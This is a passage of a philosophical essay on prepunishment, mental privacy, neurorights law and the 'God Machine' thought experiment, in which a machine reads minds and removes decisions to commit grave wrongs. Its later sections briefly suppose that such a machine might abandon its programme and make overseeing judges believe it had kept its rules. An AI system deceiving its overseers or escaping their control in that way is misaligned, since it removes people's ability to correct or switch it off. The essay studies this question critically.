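Kaiserman also considers the difficulty that anyone able to prepunish a person could usually prevent the crime instead. Ben could keep Algy in prison for another day, and as long as he might do that, he cannot know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman answers that Algy would speed whenever he got out, so Ben could prevent it only by imprisoning him for life or watching him constantly, which would be out of all proportion to the offence. Ben can therefore reasonably decide not to prevent the speeding, and then he knows that it will happen.

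An overseer could not say the same about the poisoner. It exists to prevent grave harm, and jailing him on Tuesday, releasing him on Thursday and letting his partner die would be monstrous. It could consider prepunishing him only if it knew he would commit the murder but could not stop him.

The overseer cannot both prepunish a man for a crime and successfully pre-empt it, because prepunishment requires that the crime take place. Kaiserman says that it may sometimes be right to lock someone up to avert a threat, but that this is not punishment, because there is no crime to punish. Smilansky uses "prepunishment" more broadly, so that it may prevent the crime, but this does not rescue New's argument. Ben can claim that Algy deserves a night in prison because Algy really will speed, but if the overseer stops the poisoner on Wednesday, the poisoner commits no murder on Thursday for which he could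 deserve punishment.

| Response | What would justify it | Does the poisoning happen? | What would show it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing the intention | The decision he has made | Perhaps | Evidence that he had not decided |
| Prepunishment | The poisoning he will commit | Yes | He does not pour the poison |
| Pre-emption | The danger to his partner | Not if it works | Often nothing |

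Prepunishment has an odd advantage over pre-emption here, since Ben will learn by the following afternoon whether he jailed the right man.

So even if Kaiserman's defence fully succeeds, it does little to support an overseer that acts pre-emptively. The overseer could hold the poisoner guilty only of what he had already done by Wednesday, such as making his decision and buying the poison. Otherwise it would need a reason to interfere with him that did not depend on guilt.

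### People who would have committed a crime

Someone might still want to punish the poisoner for the murder he would have committed. He had made up his mind, and only the overseer's intervention kept him from killing. It seems mere luck that he is not a murderer, and many philosophers doubt that luck should affect how much blame a person deserves.

Daniel Statman connected prepunishment with this problem of moral luck in 1997, and pointed out that the same reasoning applies to bad character. A man with a violent temper whom nobody has ever provoked might also have killed if the wrong person had insulted him in a bar. He was lucky that nobody did, just as the poisoner was lucky that the overseer stepped in. If luck cannot reduce what the poisoner deserves, it is hard to see why it should reduce what this man deserves, even though he has never planned or even imagined hurting anyone. An overseer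 that flagged someone's disposition would then, in effect, be finding that person guilty.

Most people would reject that result, and they can still hold that the poisoner has done wrong. The poisoner has made a choice, whereas the other man has not chosen what he would do in a quarrel that never takes place. Mendlow allows that people can rightly blame someone for a state of mind he cannot control, such as an ingrained prejudice, but he separates such blame from criminal punishment. An overseer might have good reason to steer the man with the temper away from a fight, but the man has made no decision that a court could charge him with.

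## Privacy of thought when the reader is a machine

The man with the violent temper might still object if he learned that the overseer had read his thoughts, and so might the poisoner, even if he admitted that his decision was wrong. People who object to mind-reading machines often fail to separate three complaints: that somebody has read their thoughts, that somebody has judged them for those thoughts, and that somebody has changed what they think.

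### Reading, judging and altering

Suppose a sleep laboratory could record dreams. A technician records the poisoner's dream about his partner's funeral and files it under a number without forming any opinion of him. She has read his mind but hasn't judged or changed it.

A colleague might see a man scowling in a meeting and tell everyone that he wants to kill someone. She would be judging him for a thought she had not read, and he might have been scowling because of a toothache. A government might put a calming drug in the water supply, which would reduce the man's anger even though no official knew he was angry or would have objected to his anger.

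Mental privacy is a claim that others not learn the contents of one's mind without permission, so it covers the complaint about reading thoughts. The right to mental integrity, on which Mendlow bases his case against punishing thought, covers the complaint about altering them. No equivalent right covers judging people for their thoughts. Ulpian's rule forbids only punishment, the harshest form of judgment, and people can also judge others by refusing to hire them or by crossing the street to avoid them.

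The God Machine would read every mind, pick out the worst decisions and remove them. An overseer that only issued flags would read and judge minds, and whether anyone then altered them would depend on who received the flags.

### What human rights law protects

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in force since 1976, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict speech to protect public safety, but they may not interfere with freedom of thought even in a public emergency, so lawyers call that right absolute. If it protects against mind-reading, an overseer that reads minds could not be justified by the lives it saves, however many.

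In *Freedom of thought*, Ahmed Shaheed (2021), then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN system to set out comprehensively what the right contains. He proposed four elements:

1. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts.
2. Nobody may punish people for their thoughts.
3. Nobody may alter people's thoughts by impermissible means, which include coercion, direct changes to the brain and manipulation.
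4. States should maintain conditions in which people can think freely, for example through education and access to information.

The first three elements correspond to the complaints about reading, judging and altering. Shaheed explicitly extends the protection against punishment to "unexecuted intentions", so no state could punish the poisoner on Wednesday for his decision. He adds that punishing someone for a thought may violate the right even if the authorities guessed the thought wrongly, which would cover the man with the toothache.

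The protection against having one's thoughts read is less clear. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has said that no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts, and Shaheed takes this to imply a right to mental privacy. But an overseer that read the man's brain from across the street would not compel him, and he might never find out. A lawyer could argue that this is worse than compulsion because the man has no chance to refuse, while another could argue that the committee was thinking of interrogations and that its statement doesn't cover this case.

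In *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues that this kind of uncertainty affects the whole right, which he called "effectively hollow" in an interview with Nautilus. Nobody has settled what counts as a thought, what counts as a violation, whether the right should be absolute, or what would justify overriding it if it is not. The European Court of Human Rights has decided only a handful of cases about it. McCarthy-Jones suggests that lawyers neglected the right because they assumed that nobody could get at the mind.

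A fuller definition would be hard to agree on, because the more an absolute right covers, the more problems it causes. McCarthy-Jones wants it to cover diaries and internet searches. He relies on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that thinking can extend beyond the skull, so that a notebook can serve as the memory of someone with dementia. If a court agreed, the police could not read the poisoner's diary, even after the murder and with a warrant. Shaheed notes that this would complicate the work of the justice system, and that the ordinary right to privacy already protects diaries, though less strongly.

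The law could keep the ban on punishing thought absolute but let courts weigh mental privacy against other interests, as they do when the police ask to search a house. McCarthy-Jones can imagine a judge granting a warrant to search a mind, though he worries that this could lead to people being punished for dangerous thoughts. Such a warrant would not cover an overseer that read everyone's mind, because judges grant warrants based on evidence about a particular person.

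American law has not settled the more basic question of whether the First Amendment protects thought in itself or only thought connected to expression. The law professor Adam Kolber examines this question in *Two Views of First Amendment Thought Privacy*. If the connection is required, the poisoner who tells nobody about his plan may have less protection than if he had written about it.

### Neurorights and UNESCO's recommendation

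Neurorights are proposed or existing legal rights that protect the brain and the information it produces. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that its headset had recorded from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar protections in 2025. The US state laws apply mainly to companies, so they would do little to restrain a government-run overseer.

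In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls on states to prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states". It also says that policies on neural data should require a person's explicit consent or some other legal basis. A government that passed a statute authorising the overseer could claim a legal basis and argue that its surveillance was neither unlawful nor arbitrary.

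The Recommendation is non-binding guidance for national policy (UN News, 2025). It could still become a starting point for binding laws, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, which notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on artificial intelligence partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

### Plans inferred from conduct

An overseer might be able to work out the poisoner's plan from the quarrel, his internet searches and the purchase, without any brain data. McCarthy-Jones calls this "behavior-reading" and told Nautilus that it may be a more immediate threat than brain-reading.

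Casinos already detect one kind of private thought without a brain scanner. A blackjack player who counts cards keeps a running calculation in his head. Kolber notes that the player's bets rise and fall in a pattern that would almost never arise by chance, and software can help to spot it.

Laws differ on whether inferences of this kind get the same protection as brain data. California's definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so it would not cover a plan inferred from shopping records. UNESCO's Recommendation does cover non-neural data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban would apply to a flag based only on the man's temper, but not to a system that helped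 officers assess someone's involvement in a crime from objective facts, such as a purchase of poison.

A good reason not to give people an absolute right against inference is that they constantly infer one another's thoughts from conduct. A barmaid who notices the man staring at his partner's glass has done nothing wrong. McCarthy-Jones replies that humans evolved to conceal their thoughts as well as to guess them, and that a machine overwhelms these defences, creating a large imbalance of power. He cites *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), in which the European Court of Human Rights treated an imbalance of power as a source of improper influence. But that case concerned military officers who pressed their religion on subordinates, so it supports a complaint about altering thoughts better than one about reading them.

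The man has much the same reason to object whether the overseer learns of his decision from his neurons or from his receipts, because he told no one about it. He has more control over the receipts, since he can pay cash or stay at home, whereas his brain is with him wherever he goes.

An authority can also act on a person's thoughts while citing his conduct as the reason. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette*, which McCarthy-Jones describes, a convicted sex offender who had completed his sentence drove to a park, watched children, had sexual thoughts about them and left. An anonymous source told officials about the thoughts, and the city banned him from all its parks. Three federal appeal judges struck down the ban in 2003 because it punished "pure thought". The full court restored it the following year, reasoning that the city had responded to his actions. But the city probably wouldn't have banned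 a man for watching a playground if it hadn't known what he was thinking. An overseer could use the same reasoning against almost anyone by waiting for them to do something trivial, such as walking past a chemist's shop.

### A machine that tells no one

Does an overseer invade privacy if it reads everything but tells no one and keeps nothing? The American judge Richard Posner suggested in 2005, while defending automated intelligence-gathering, that a computer sifting through private messages does not invade anyone's privacy, because it is not sentient. In his view, the danger to privacy begins when an officer reads what the computer has picked out.

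Whether he is right depends partly on what privacy is. On access accounts, such as Ruth Gavison's, a person has privacy to the extent that others lack access to him and to information about him. On control accounts, which owe much to Alan Westin, privacy is the ability to decide what others learn. McCarthy-Jones adapts Westin's definition, describing mental privacy as a person's ability to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about his thoughts.

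The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a case that separates the two accounts. A neighbour invents an X-ray device that can see through walls. The householder immediately loses control over who can look at her, but Thomson holds that the neighbour does not violate her right to privacy until he points the device at her house. In the opposite case, a man tells a whole bar how much he hates his partner. He controls what others learn but keeps very little private. Both cases favour access accounts, although the householder can still complain that her privacy now depends on her neighbour's self-restraint.

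On a control account, the silent overseer clearly takes away the poisoner's mental privacy, since he never let it in and can't shut it out. On an access account, the answer depends on whether the overseer counts as one of the "others" with access. A simple filter that searches for the word "poison" probably doesn't count. A superintelligent overseer might understand the man's hatred better than his wife does, even if it had no conscious experience. Posner's test, whether the reader is sentient, seems to be the wrong one here, because people mostly fear exposure for what the reader might do. They worry more about an unconscious system that can send the police than about a person who will never tell anyone.

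A machine that told no one anything would also be useless as an overseer, because it could not warn the partner. A useful overseer could not forget everything immediately either, because it would have to remember Monday's reading on Tuesday to see whether the man's resolve was lasting. The imaginary machine is therefore useful for testing theories of privacy, but it is a poor description of any machine that could prevent a murder.

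### The argument from an all-knowing God

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2016), the philosophers who invented the God Machine, argue that its reading of minds would violate no one's right to privacy:

1. An omniscient God would know everything that goes on in people's minds.
2. If people had a right to privacy, God would necessarily violate it.
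3. A God who violated people's rights could not be perfectly good.
4. But nobody complains that God violates their privacy.
5. So perhaps people have no such right, and then the machine does not violate it either.

People have complained about God watching them. In the Bible, Job asks the "watcher of men" when he will look away. Jean-Paul Sartre recalls in his memoir *The Words* that as a boy he burned a small rug while playing with matches. He was hiding the damage when he felt God's gaze inside his head, and he flew into a rage at God's indiscretion.

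Someone who sympathises with Sartre can accept the first three steps and conclude that an omniscient God would not be perfectly good. Persson and Savulescu cannot easily object, because they say in the same paper that a God who allows the torture of children gives people reason to doubt his goodness.

Believers who don't mind God knowing their thoughts may also have reasons that don't apply to a machine. God, as they conceive him, cannot avoid knowing their thoughts, whereas engineers would choose to build the overseer. Nor does he make mistakes, sell data or answer to a government. Persson and Savulescu anticipate the worry that the machine might malfunction, and reply that it might be more reliable than a God who permits atrocities. Their reply compares how well each would protect people from violence, but doesn't address the risk that someone would break into the machine's records.

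Their conclusion is also hard to accept. If nobody has a right to privacy, a man who secretly reads his wife's diary violates no right of hers. It is easier to suppose that privacy protects people from those who could use what they learn to shame, cheat or control them. God, as most believers imagine him, does none of this. The argument may then show that a completely sealed machine would do little harm to privacy. But once the overseer flags someone to a police officer, it has given the information to the kind of person privacy is supposed to protect him from.

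### The case for an unjudged inner life

So far the complaint has been that someone reads thoughts, but the philosopher George Sher defends a view that bears on judging them. *A Wild West of the Mind* (Sher, 2019) argues that the purely mental realm is "best regarded as a morality-free zone", in which no thoughts or attitudes are forbidden or required (quoted in Schauer, 2021, *Freedom of Thought?*).

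If the zone includes intentions, Sher's view conflicts with Mendlow's claim that deciding to kill someone already wrongs that person. The partner's resentment on discovering the plan counts against Sher's view. Sher's view is more plausible for fantasies and wishes, which often arise involuntarily and don't commit the man to doing anything.

One practical argument for leaving people's inner lives unjudged does not depend on Sher's thesis. People sometimes give up a bad impulse by following it through in imagination. The poisoner pictures the glass, his partner's face and the telephone call to the widow, and is disgusted. If he had not imagined the murder on Monday, he might have felt that disgust too late, on Thursday, or not at all. McCarthy-Jones draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the desires that arise in people and their reflection on whether to endorse them.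 People have to let a desire arise before they can reflect on it and reject it.

A person who knew that an overseer was judging each of his mental images might try to suppress some of them, but this may not work. In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think about a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. The participants rang it repeatedly. When the researchers later invited them to think about the bear, they did so more often than people who had not first tried to suppress the thought.

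But imagining a crime can also make it more likely. People who decide when and where they will do something are more likely to do it, and the same hour of rehearsal might settle those details for the poisoner. Nobody could be sure at the start of the hour whether it would make the crime more likely. This uncertainty is a reason for an overseer not to act on rehearsal alone, but a weaker reason not to look, since the rehearsal may end in a plan.

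### Whether surveillance changes what people think

McCarthy-Jones thinks the best argument for mental privacy is that people will begin to censor their thoughts if they cannot keep them private. If he is right, an overseer could change how people think just by letting them know that it reads their minds.

His main evidence is a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker of Google searches before and after June 2013, when leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed large-scale internet surveillance. Searches for terms that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the government fell by about 10 per cent. Searches for personally embarrassing terms also fell significantly, although few people can have thought the agency was looking for those. Jonathon Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles also dropped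 after the leaks.

Like other before-and-after comparisons, the study can't rule out that other news that summer affected what people looked up. The data show only total searches, so nobody can tell whether many people became slightly more careful or a few stopped searching entirely, and some may have switched to another search engine. The surveillance had also begun before June 2013 and only became public then, so the study doesn't measure the effects of an overseer that nobody had heard of.

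The study also measured what people typed. McCarthy-Jones counts internet searches as thought, and on that view the fall shows directly that people censored their thinking. Otherwise it shows only that people were more careful about what they typed, and they may have kept wondering about the same things.

Some evidence suggests that pressure can change what people think as well as what they say. In an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe, participants said whatever came to mind in response to each of 15 words, and received electric shocks after five of their answers. After the shocks stopped, they gave those answers less often, and some did not realise why. But an electric shock a few seconds after a word is a much more direct punishment than a small chance of a police visit, and the experimenters, too, could observe only what people said.

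Schauer questions whether such effects are a special kind of wrong. He doubts that making some thoughts more burdensome differs profoundly from using highly effective persuasion, which people often accept. One reply is that people can answer a persuader or walk away, but nobody could get away from an overseer that read every mind.

### A filter that releases only a flag

The designers could try to meet these objections by restricting what the overseer reports. It would still read everyone's thoughts, but it would output only a flag with a name, a probability and perhaps a date.

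The US Supreme Court has accepted a similar argument about drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it held that letting a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage is not a search, because the sniff reveals only whether the luggage contains drugs. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), it added that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband. By the same reasoning, a filter that revealed only plans to murder would not violate anyone's legitimate privacy interests.

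Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible drug-sniffing dog is a legal fiction. The overseer would not be infallible either, and most of its flags for murder could be false because murder is so rare. Comparing the overseer to the dog also assumes that a plan, like a bag of cocaine, is illegal to possess, but under Shaheed's account of freedom of thought, people may not be punished for intentions they have not carried out.

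The filter is the strongest answer to the complaint about mind reading. If the overseer never flags someone, no human being learns anything about his mind. He has then lost no privacy on an access account that counts only access by people, but he has still lost it on a control account, because the machine reads his mind without his permission. Someone who is flagged is much worse off on either account, because the one fact revealed about him is the most damaging one.

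The objection to being judged still applies, and it applies to everyone, because the overseer has to assess the millions of people it clears as well as the few it flags. Officials could also easily reset the filter to look for adultery or dissent, and it would look the same from outside. Shaheed cites reports that the Chinese government already uses biometrics, digital surveillance and personal data to look for "extremist" or "unhealthy thought".

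The filter does not directly change what anyone thinks. If people trusted it, it might reduce self-censorship, because they would not need to worry about embarrassing thoughts that were not plans to kill. Nobody has tested this, and the fall in embarrassing searches after the Snowden leaks suggests that people don't distinguish carefully between what their watchers are looking for and what they aren't. The filter also does not limit what the police do to the man's mind after they receive his name.

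Sealing the overseer also makes its flags harder to dispute. If the police receive only a name and a probability, the man who rehearses a revenge fantasy every night has nothing specific to answer. To show that it is only a fantasy, he would need to know what the overseer relied on, and the police would need to see it too. The designers could let only him unlock his record and decide what to show, but an officer might take a refusal to show it as a sign of guilt.

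## Freedom under a machine that would stop the worst decisions

An overseer that releases only a flag relies on the police to stop the poisoner, whereas the God Machine would change his mind directly. Savulescu and Persson (2012) invented the machine in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* to answer the objection that using biology to make people more moral would destroy their freedom. The paper, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, presents the machine in a story set in 2050.

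### How the machine works

In the story, engineers can modify the neurons of human embryos so that each cell sends a signal when it fires and can be controlled by light from outside. A worldwide network passes these signals to the God Machine, a self-teaching computer completed in 2045. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing.

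The machine rarely intervenes. It acts only to prevent gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, and ignores minor lies and infidelities. If it changed a would-be poisoner's mind, he would think he had changed it himself. He would feel revulsion at the thought of killing an innocent man and credit his moral education. People know that the machine exists, but not how often it acts. Some who prize complete freedom take extra classes and therapy to rid themselves of evil intentions, so that the machine never has a reason to interfere with them.

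Persson and Savulescu have given two versions of when the machine acts. In the 2012 version, it intervenes once someone has formed an intention to murder and will inescapably act on it. In the 2016 version, it intervenes when someone is about to decide on such a wrong, or immediately after he has decided. The 2016 machine would change the poisoner's mind on Monday, while the 2012 machine might wait until Thursday evening and would not intervene at all if he was going to drop the plan anyway. If would-be murderers give up their intentions as often as people in the psychological studies do, the 2016 machine would alter many minds that were going to change without help.

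It is also unclear which acts the machine would prevent. In the story, people disagree about whether it should stop adultery and cheating in exams, and the machine itself decides to prevent only acts that would send someone to prison, so the prisons close. But the 2016 paper gives tax evasion as an example of a wrong that people could still commit, and many countries imprison people for that. Prison is also a bad test where a government jails its critics, because the machine would remove people's decisions to criticise the government.

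Savulescu and Persson argue that someone who voluntarily connected to the machine would keep his autonomy. They compare this person to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to his death. They would let people connected as children choose as adults whether to disconnect. But they accept that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so some adults would have to be connected against their will. These adults would lose some autonomy, but Savulescu and Persson hold that the well-being and basic rights of everyone else outweigh that loss.

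### Frankfurt's idle device

Most people would never decide to commit murder, so the machine would never change their minds. Persson and Savulescu argue that these people remain free. They rely on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 argument against the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what he does only if he could have done otherwise.

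In their version of his example, someone considers the reasons for and against an act and decides to do the right thing. A mechanism in his brain would have forced this decision if he had started to decide to do wrong. He never did, so the mechanism stayed idle. Although he could not have decided to do wrong, he decided for the same reasons as a person with no such mechanism, and it is hard to see why he should deserve less praise. They conclude that responsibility depends on what actually led to the decision, not on what would have happened if he had started to decide differently.

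Suppose the poisoner remembers an old kindness of his partner's and throws the poison away. If the God Machine played no part, the decision was his and he deserves some credit for it, but he deserves none if the machine caused the change, even though his memory and feelings are the same in both cases.

Robert Kane and David Widerker have raised a problem with how such a mechanism could know when to act. If some earlier sign guarantees what the person will decide, his decision is already determined, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he was responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, he could still decide to do wrong before the mechanism acts. The God Machine could avoid this problem by waiting until just after the decision. But then the person was able to decide otherwise, and the machine only reverses what he decided.

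### Harris and the locked room

The freedom objection came from John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he argued that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are old ones, such as education and parental supervision, or techniques that improve people's thinking in general. He took the phrase "freedom to fall" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". For Harris, merely happening to do no evil does not make someone good, because being good requires choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong.

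He compares the person with the idle mechanism to someone who does not know that the room he is in is locked, and so is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that he is not free to leave, but they say that if he wants to stay, he stays freely, because the lock has no effect on his deliberation. They add a case in which he doesn't know whether the door is locked and could check, but doesn't bother because he wants to stay. They argue that it would be peculiar if whether he stayed freely depended on something he had freely chosen not to find out.

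In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris answers with John Locke's seventeenth-century example of a man in a locked room, the model for cases like Frankfurt's. The man stays voluntarily, but he "is not at liberty not to stay". Harris also imagines that a government has secretly cancelled someone's passport. He thinks it would be odd to say that this did the owner no harm as long as he never tried to travel. Similarly, if the God Machine erased Harris's knowledge of Italian while he slept, it would wrong him even if he died without ever trying to speak it again.

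These replies partly address different questions. Persson and Savulescu are mainly asking whether someone acted freely and deserves praise, while Harris is asking what options that person had. A man who would never hurt anyone could deserve full praise for his decency and still have lost the option of murder. Persson and Savulescu concede this loss. They say the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law but could not commit the gravest wrongs under the machine. They count any interference with freedom as bad in itself and think only the prevention of something worse can justify it.

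Harris also tries to show that anyone who follows Frankfurt must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. Persson and Savulescu reconstruct his argument as follows:

1. If "ought" implies "can", determinism is false.
2. If determinism is false, the principle of alternate possibilities is true.
3. So anyone who denies the principle of alternate possibilities must deny that "ought" implies "can".

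They point out that Harris elsewhere calls some version of compatibilism probably right, and a compatibilist would reject the first step. They also think the conclusion is false. A man in a locked room may have a duty to stay, and he is able to stay, so he can have this duty without being able to leave. Likewise, the poisoner can fulfil his duty to spare his partner even if the machine has made the murder impossible.

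Harris and his critics still disagree about how much the lost freedom to commit an atrocity is worth. People have obvious reasons to value the options that a passport or a language gives them, but Persson and Savulescu think any good in that freedom is "vanishingly small" compared with the harm to the victim.

Harris also values this freedom because the machine would keep people from learning from their moral mistakes. His critics reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft, and that some lessons do too much harm to be worth learning. They quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother about parents who abused their small daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil if it takes such suffering. This is a strong reply to the claim that people need murders to learn from. But the machine might also leave the poisoner with the false belief that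 his conscience had stopped him when he most needed it, and he might then trust himself too much the next time he felt humiliated.

### What the freedom to fall is

In *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Pugh shows that Harris uses his phrase ambiguously, sometimes to mean freedom of action (being able to do wrong) and sometimes freedom of choice (being able to decide to do wrong).

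Pugh illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a treatment makes the violent Alex sick whenever he begins to form an intention to attack someone. Alex loses freedom of action because he can't go through with the attack. He would lose freedom of choice if a different treatment changed his feelings so that he never decided on violence. Savulescu and Persson wrote in 2012 that people under the God Machine could still choose to do wrong but could not act on that choice. The 2016 version allows the machine to step in before the decision, in which case people cannot make that choice either.

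Pugh suggests that Harris values the two freedoms together, for a reason like Aristotle's. Aristotle thought that a flourishing life consists in acting virtuously, not just in having a good character. On this reading, a person's decisions must be able to make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the partner survives whether the man decides to spare him or kill him. Everyone would then lose the ability to make this kind of difference, including people who have never wanted to hurt anybody.

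He doubts that even this version of the objection succeeds. Responsibility may require only that a person controls whether he or the machine is the author of his good behaviour, not that he controls the outcome. Aristotle also believed that a flourishing life needs things like friends and wealth, which violent people can take away, so stopping violence might protect more flourishing than it prevents. Anyone who measures well-being by pleasure has little reason to accept Aristotle's account of it.

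Pugh then presents a dilemma for arguments like Harris's. A US naval correctional unit painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink after studies suggested that the colour calmed people, and violent confrontations fell. (Oliver Genschow and colleagues tested the colour in a Swiss prison in 2015 and found no such effect, but Pugh's argument requires only that the effect be possible.) The paint was meant to change prisoners' feelings without their consent, yet few people object to it. If the freedom to fall outweighs preventing murder, the paint seems to violate something that nobody should ever violate. If the freedom is worth less than that, preventing murder may well outweigh it.

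One response is to look for a morally important difference between the paint and the machine. Pugh mentions Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel's suggestion that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see that the wall is pink and wonder how it is affecting him, whereas the poisoner cannot detect the God Machine. This would explain why the machine's secrecy is troubling, though an overseer could remove the secrecy by telling people afterwards what it had done.

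### Whether an intention can simply be removed

The machine is supposed to remove one decision and leave the rest of the person unchanged. In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (2020), Garry Young questions whether this is intelligible, given established views of how beliefs, desires, intentions and acts are related. He places an intention between a desire and the behaviour that satisfies it. If the machine removed only the poisoner's intention, the poisoner would still want his partner dead and could form the intention again a minute later.

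On Bratman's account of planning, the change would also have to extend beyond the man's intention to what he has done because of it. By Wednesday he has hidden poison in his garage and turned down an invitation for Thursday, both because of his plan. If the machine makes him forget all this, as Persson and Savulescu allow, he will not know why the poison is there. To prevent this, the machine would have to give him false memories or have the poison removed.

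It is still possible to remove an intention. People often give up a plan out of fear or shame while still wanting what it would have brought them. The machine could give the man an aversion to killing strong enough to make him give up his plan, and the revulsion in the 2012 story seems to be such an aversion. But this would add a motive he did not have, which is a larger change than deleting a decision.

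### Praise when everyone knows about the machine

Frankfurt's argument works best if the person doesn't know about the mechanism. In the 2050 story everyone knows about the God Machine, and Young argues that this affects praise. In the ordinary world, someone who refrains from a gross wrong deserves praise because he knows he could have committed it. Under the machine, people know they could not have committed one, so any praise they give themselves or others for refraining seems unwarranted.

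They would also have trouble finding out who had really refrained. Suppose 100 people decide to kill, 50 of them would give up their plans on their own, and the machine changes the minds of the other 50. All 100 remember a change of heart, but each person's has only a 50 per cent chance of being genuine. Persson and Savulescu could reply that 50 of them deserve praise even if nobody can tell which. That is true, but it would not help the poisoner find out whether he could trust himself.

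The loss would be limited, because people seldom praise one another for not committing murder, and the machine would not interfere with generosity or everyday honesty. Still, the story's claim that people who rid themselves of evil intentions remain completely free is open to dispute, as Young notes, because even they could not form a grossly immoral intention and act on it while the machine is running.

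### A ruler no one can challenge

Harris compares life under the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery, and asks how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that it would restrict freedom only slightly, and that citizens of a decent state are not slaves just because they live under laws. They also add an elected assembly that would regularly review the machine and settle borderline cases. If a permitted type of act became common, the case for preventing it would become stronger.

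The assembly could not change everything. Killing and torturing innocent people without their consent would be on a permanent black list of acts the machine always prevents, and other types of act would be on a permanent white list of acts it never prevents. If the assembly's members were about to remove something from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy but answer that democracy is fallible, citing Hitler's coming to power in 1933.

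A permanent white list could protect criticism of the government, which the 2012 rule about prison did not. But somebody has to write the lists, and no later assembly could correct their mistakes. The machine would also interfere with legislative votes, so it would no longer act only against the gravest wrongs, such as murder and torture.

Harris also worries that a machine intelligent enough for the task would think for itself and might not keep to its programme. It might conclude, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to have neither. A better list would not prevent this, because the machine might stop following it.

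Robert Sparrow takes the comparison with slavery more literally. In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), he relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with a person at will. Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still not free, because the master could stop him at any time, even if he never does. Sparrow points out that the techniques for changing a decision to murder could change other decisions too. He concludes that the God Machine, by removing the freedom to fall, removes people's freedom altogether.

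If Pettit is right, Frankfurt's argument does not protect the freedom of people whom the machine leaves alone. They may still deserve praise for what they do, just as the slave may deserve praise for his kindness, but they live at the mercy of a machine that could change their minds.

Pettit does not think that all power dominates. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that laws need not dominate citizens if the citizens can contest them and the state is forced to take account of their interests. Rules could keep the overseer from dominating people only if people could enforce them. A rule that it merely happened to follow would be no better than a master's promise to be kind. People would need a court or an assembly that could inspect and reverse the overseer's decisions and switch it off.

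The God Machine could defeat such a court because it can read and change the judges' minds. If it broke its rules, it could make the judges believe it had kept them. Physical limits on the overseer would therefore work better than rules alone. An overseer that could knock a glass out of someone's hand but could not alter minds would still be powerful, though judges would have more reason to trust their own opinion of it.

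Sparrow argues that a society would need stronger democratic institutions, national and international regulation, and citizens educated enough to resist demagogues before trusting a government with technology that reshapes motives. He suspects that a society with all of these could deal with its problems without such technology.

His claim that the machine would remove freedom altogether goes too far, because people can also dominate one another. A woman whose violent husband could kill her lives at his mercy even on days when he is gentle. The God Machine would take away his power to kill her. On Pettit's view, the machine would free many people from private domination but subject everyone to a single, much greater power. Whether they were freer overall would depend largely on whether anyone could make the machine follow its rules.

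### Changing the man's mind or spoiling the poison

An overseer could also leave the poisoner's mind alone and make the poison fail. On Wednesday night a machine replaces the powder behind the paint tins with sugar. On Thursday he pours the sugar into the whisky, and his partner lives.

Harris would not be satisfied with this, because he has a similar example. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. If the God Machine secretly swapped the painkillers for sugar pills, Harris thinks it would take away an important freedom even from people who never used the pills. But the ill person can claim a right to decide about his own death, whereas the poisoner has no such right over his partner's.

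In Pugh's terms, the swap takes away the man's freedom of action but leaves his freedom of choice. Bublitz, whom Pugh discusses, thinks people ought to stop a murder even though this restricts the murderer's freedom to do evil, but that a threat to freedom of choice would be deeply problematic. Persson and Savulescu answer complaints about autonomy by saying that nobody has a right to commit atrocities. This is a good answer if the man complains that his poison did not work, but a weaker one if he complains that a machine altered his mind, because he could have a right to mental integrity, as Mendlow argues, without having any right to kill.

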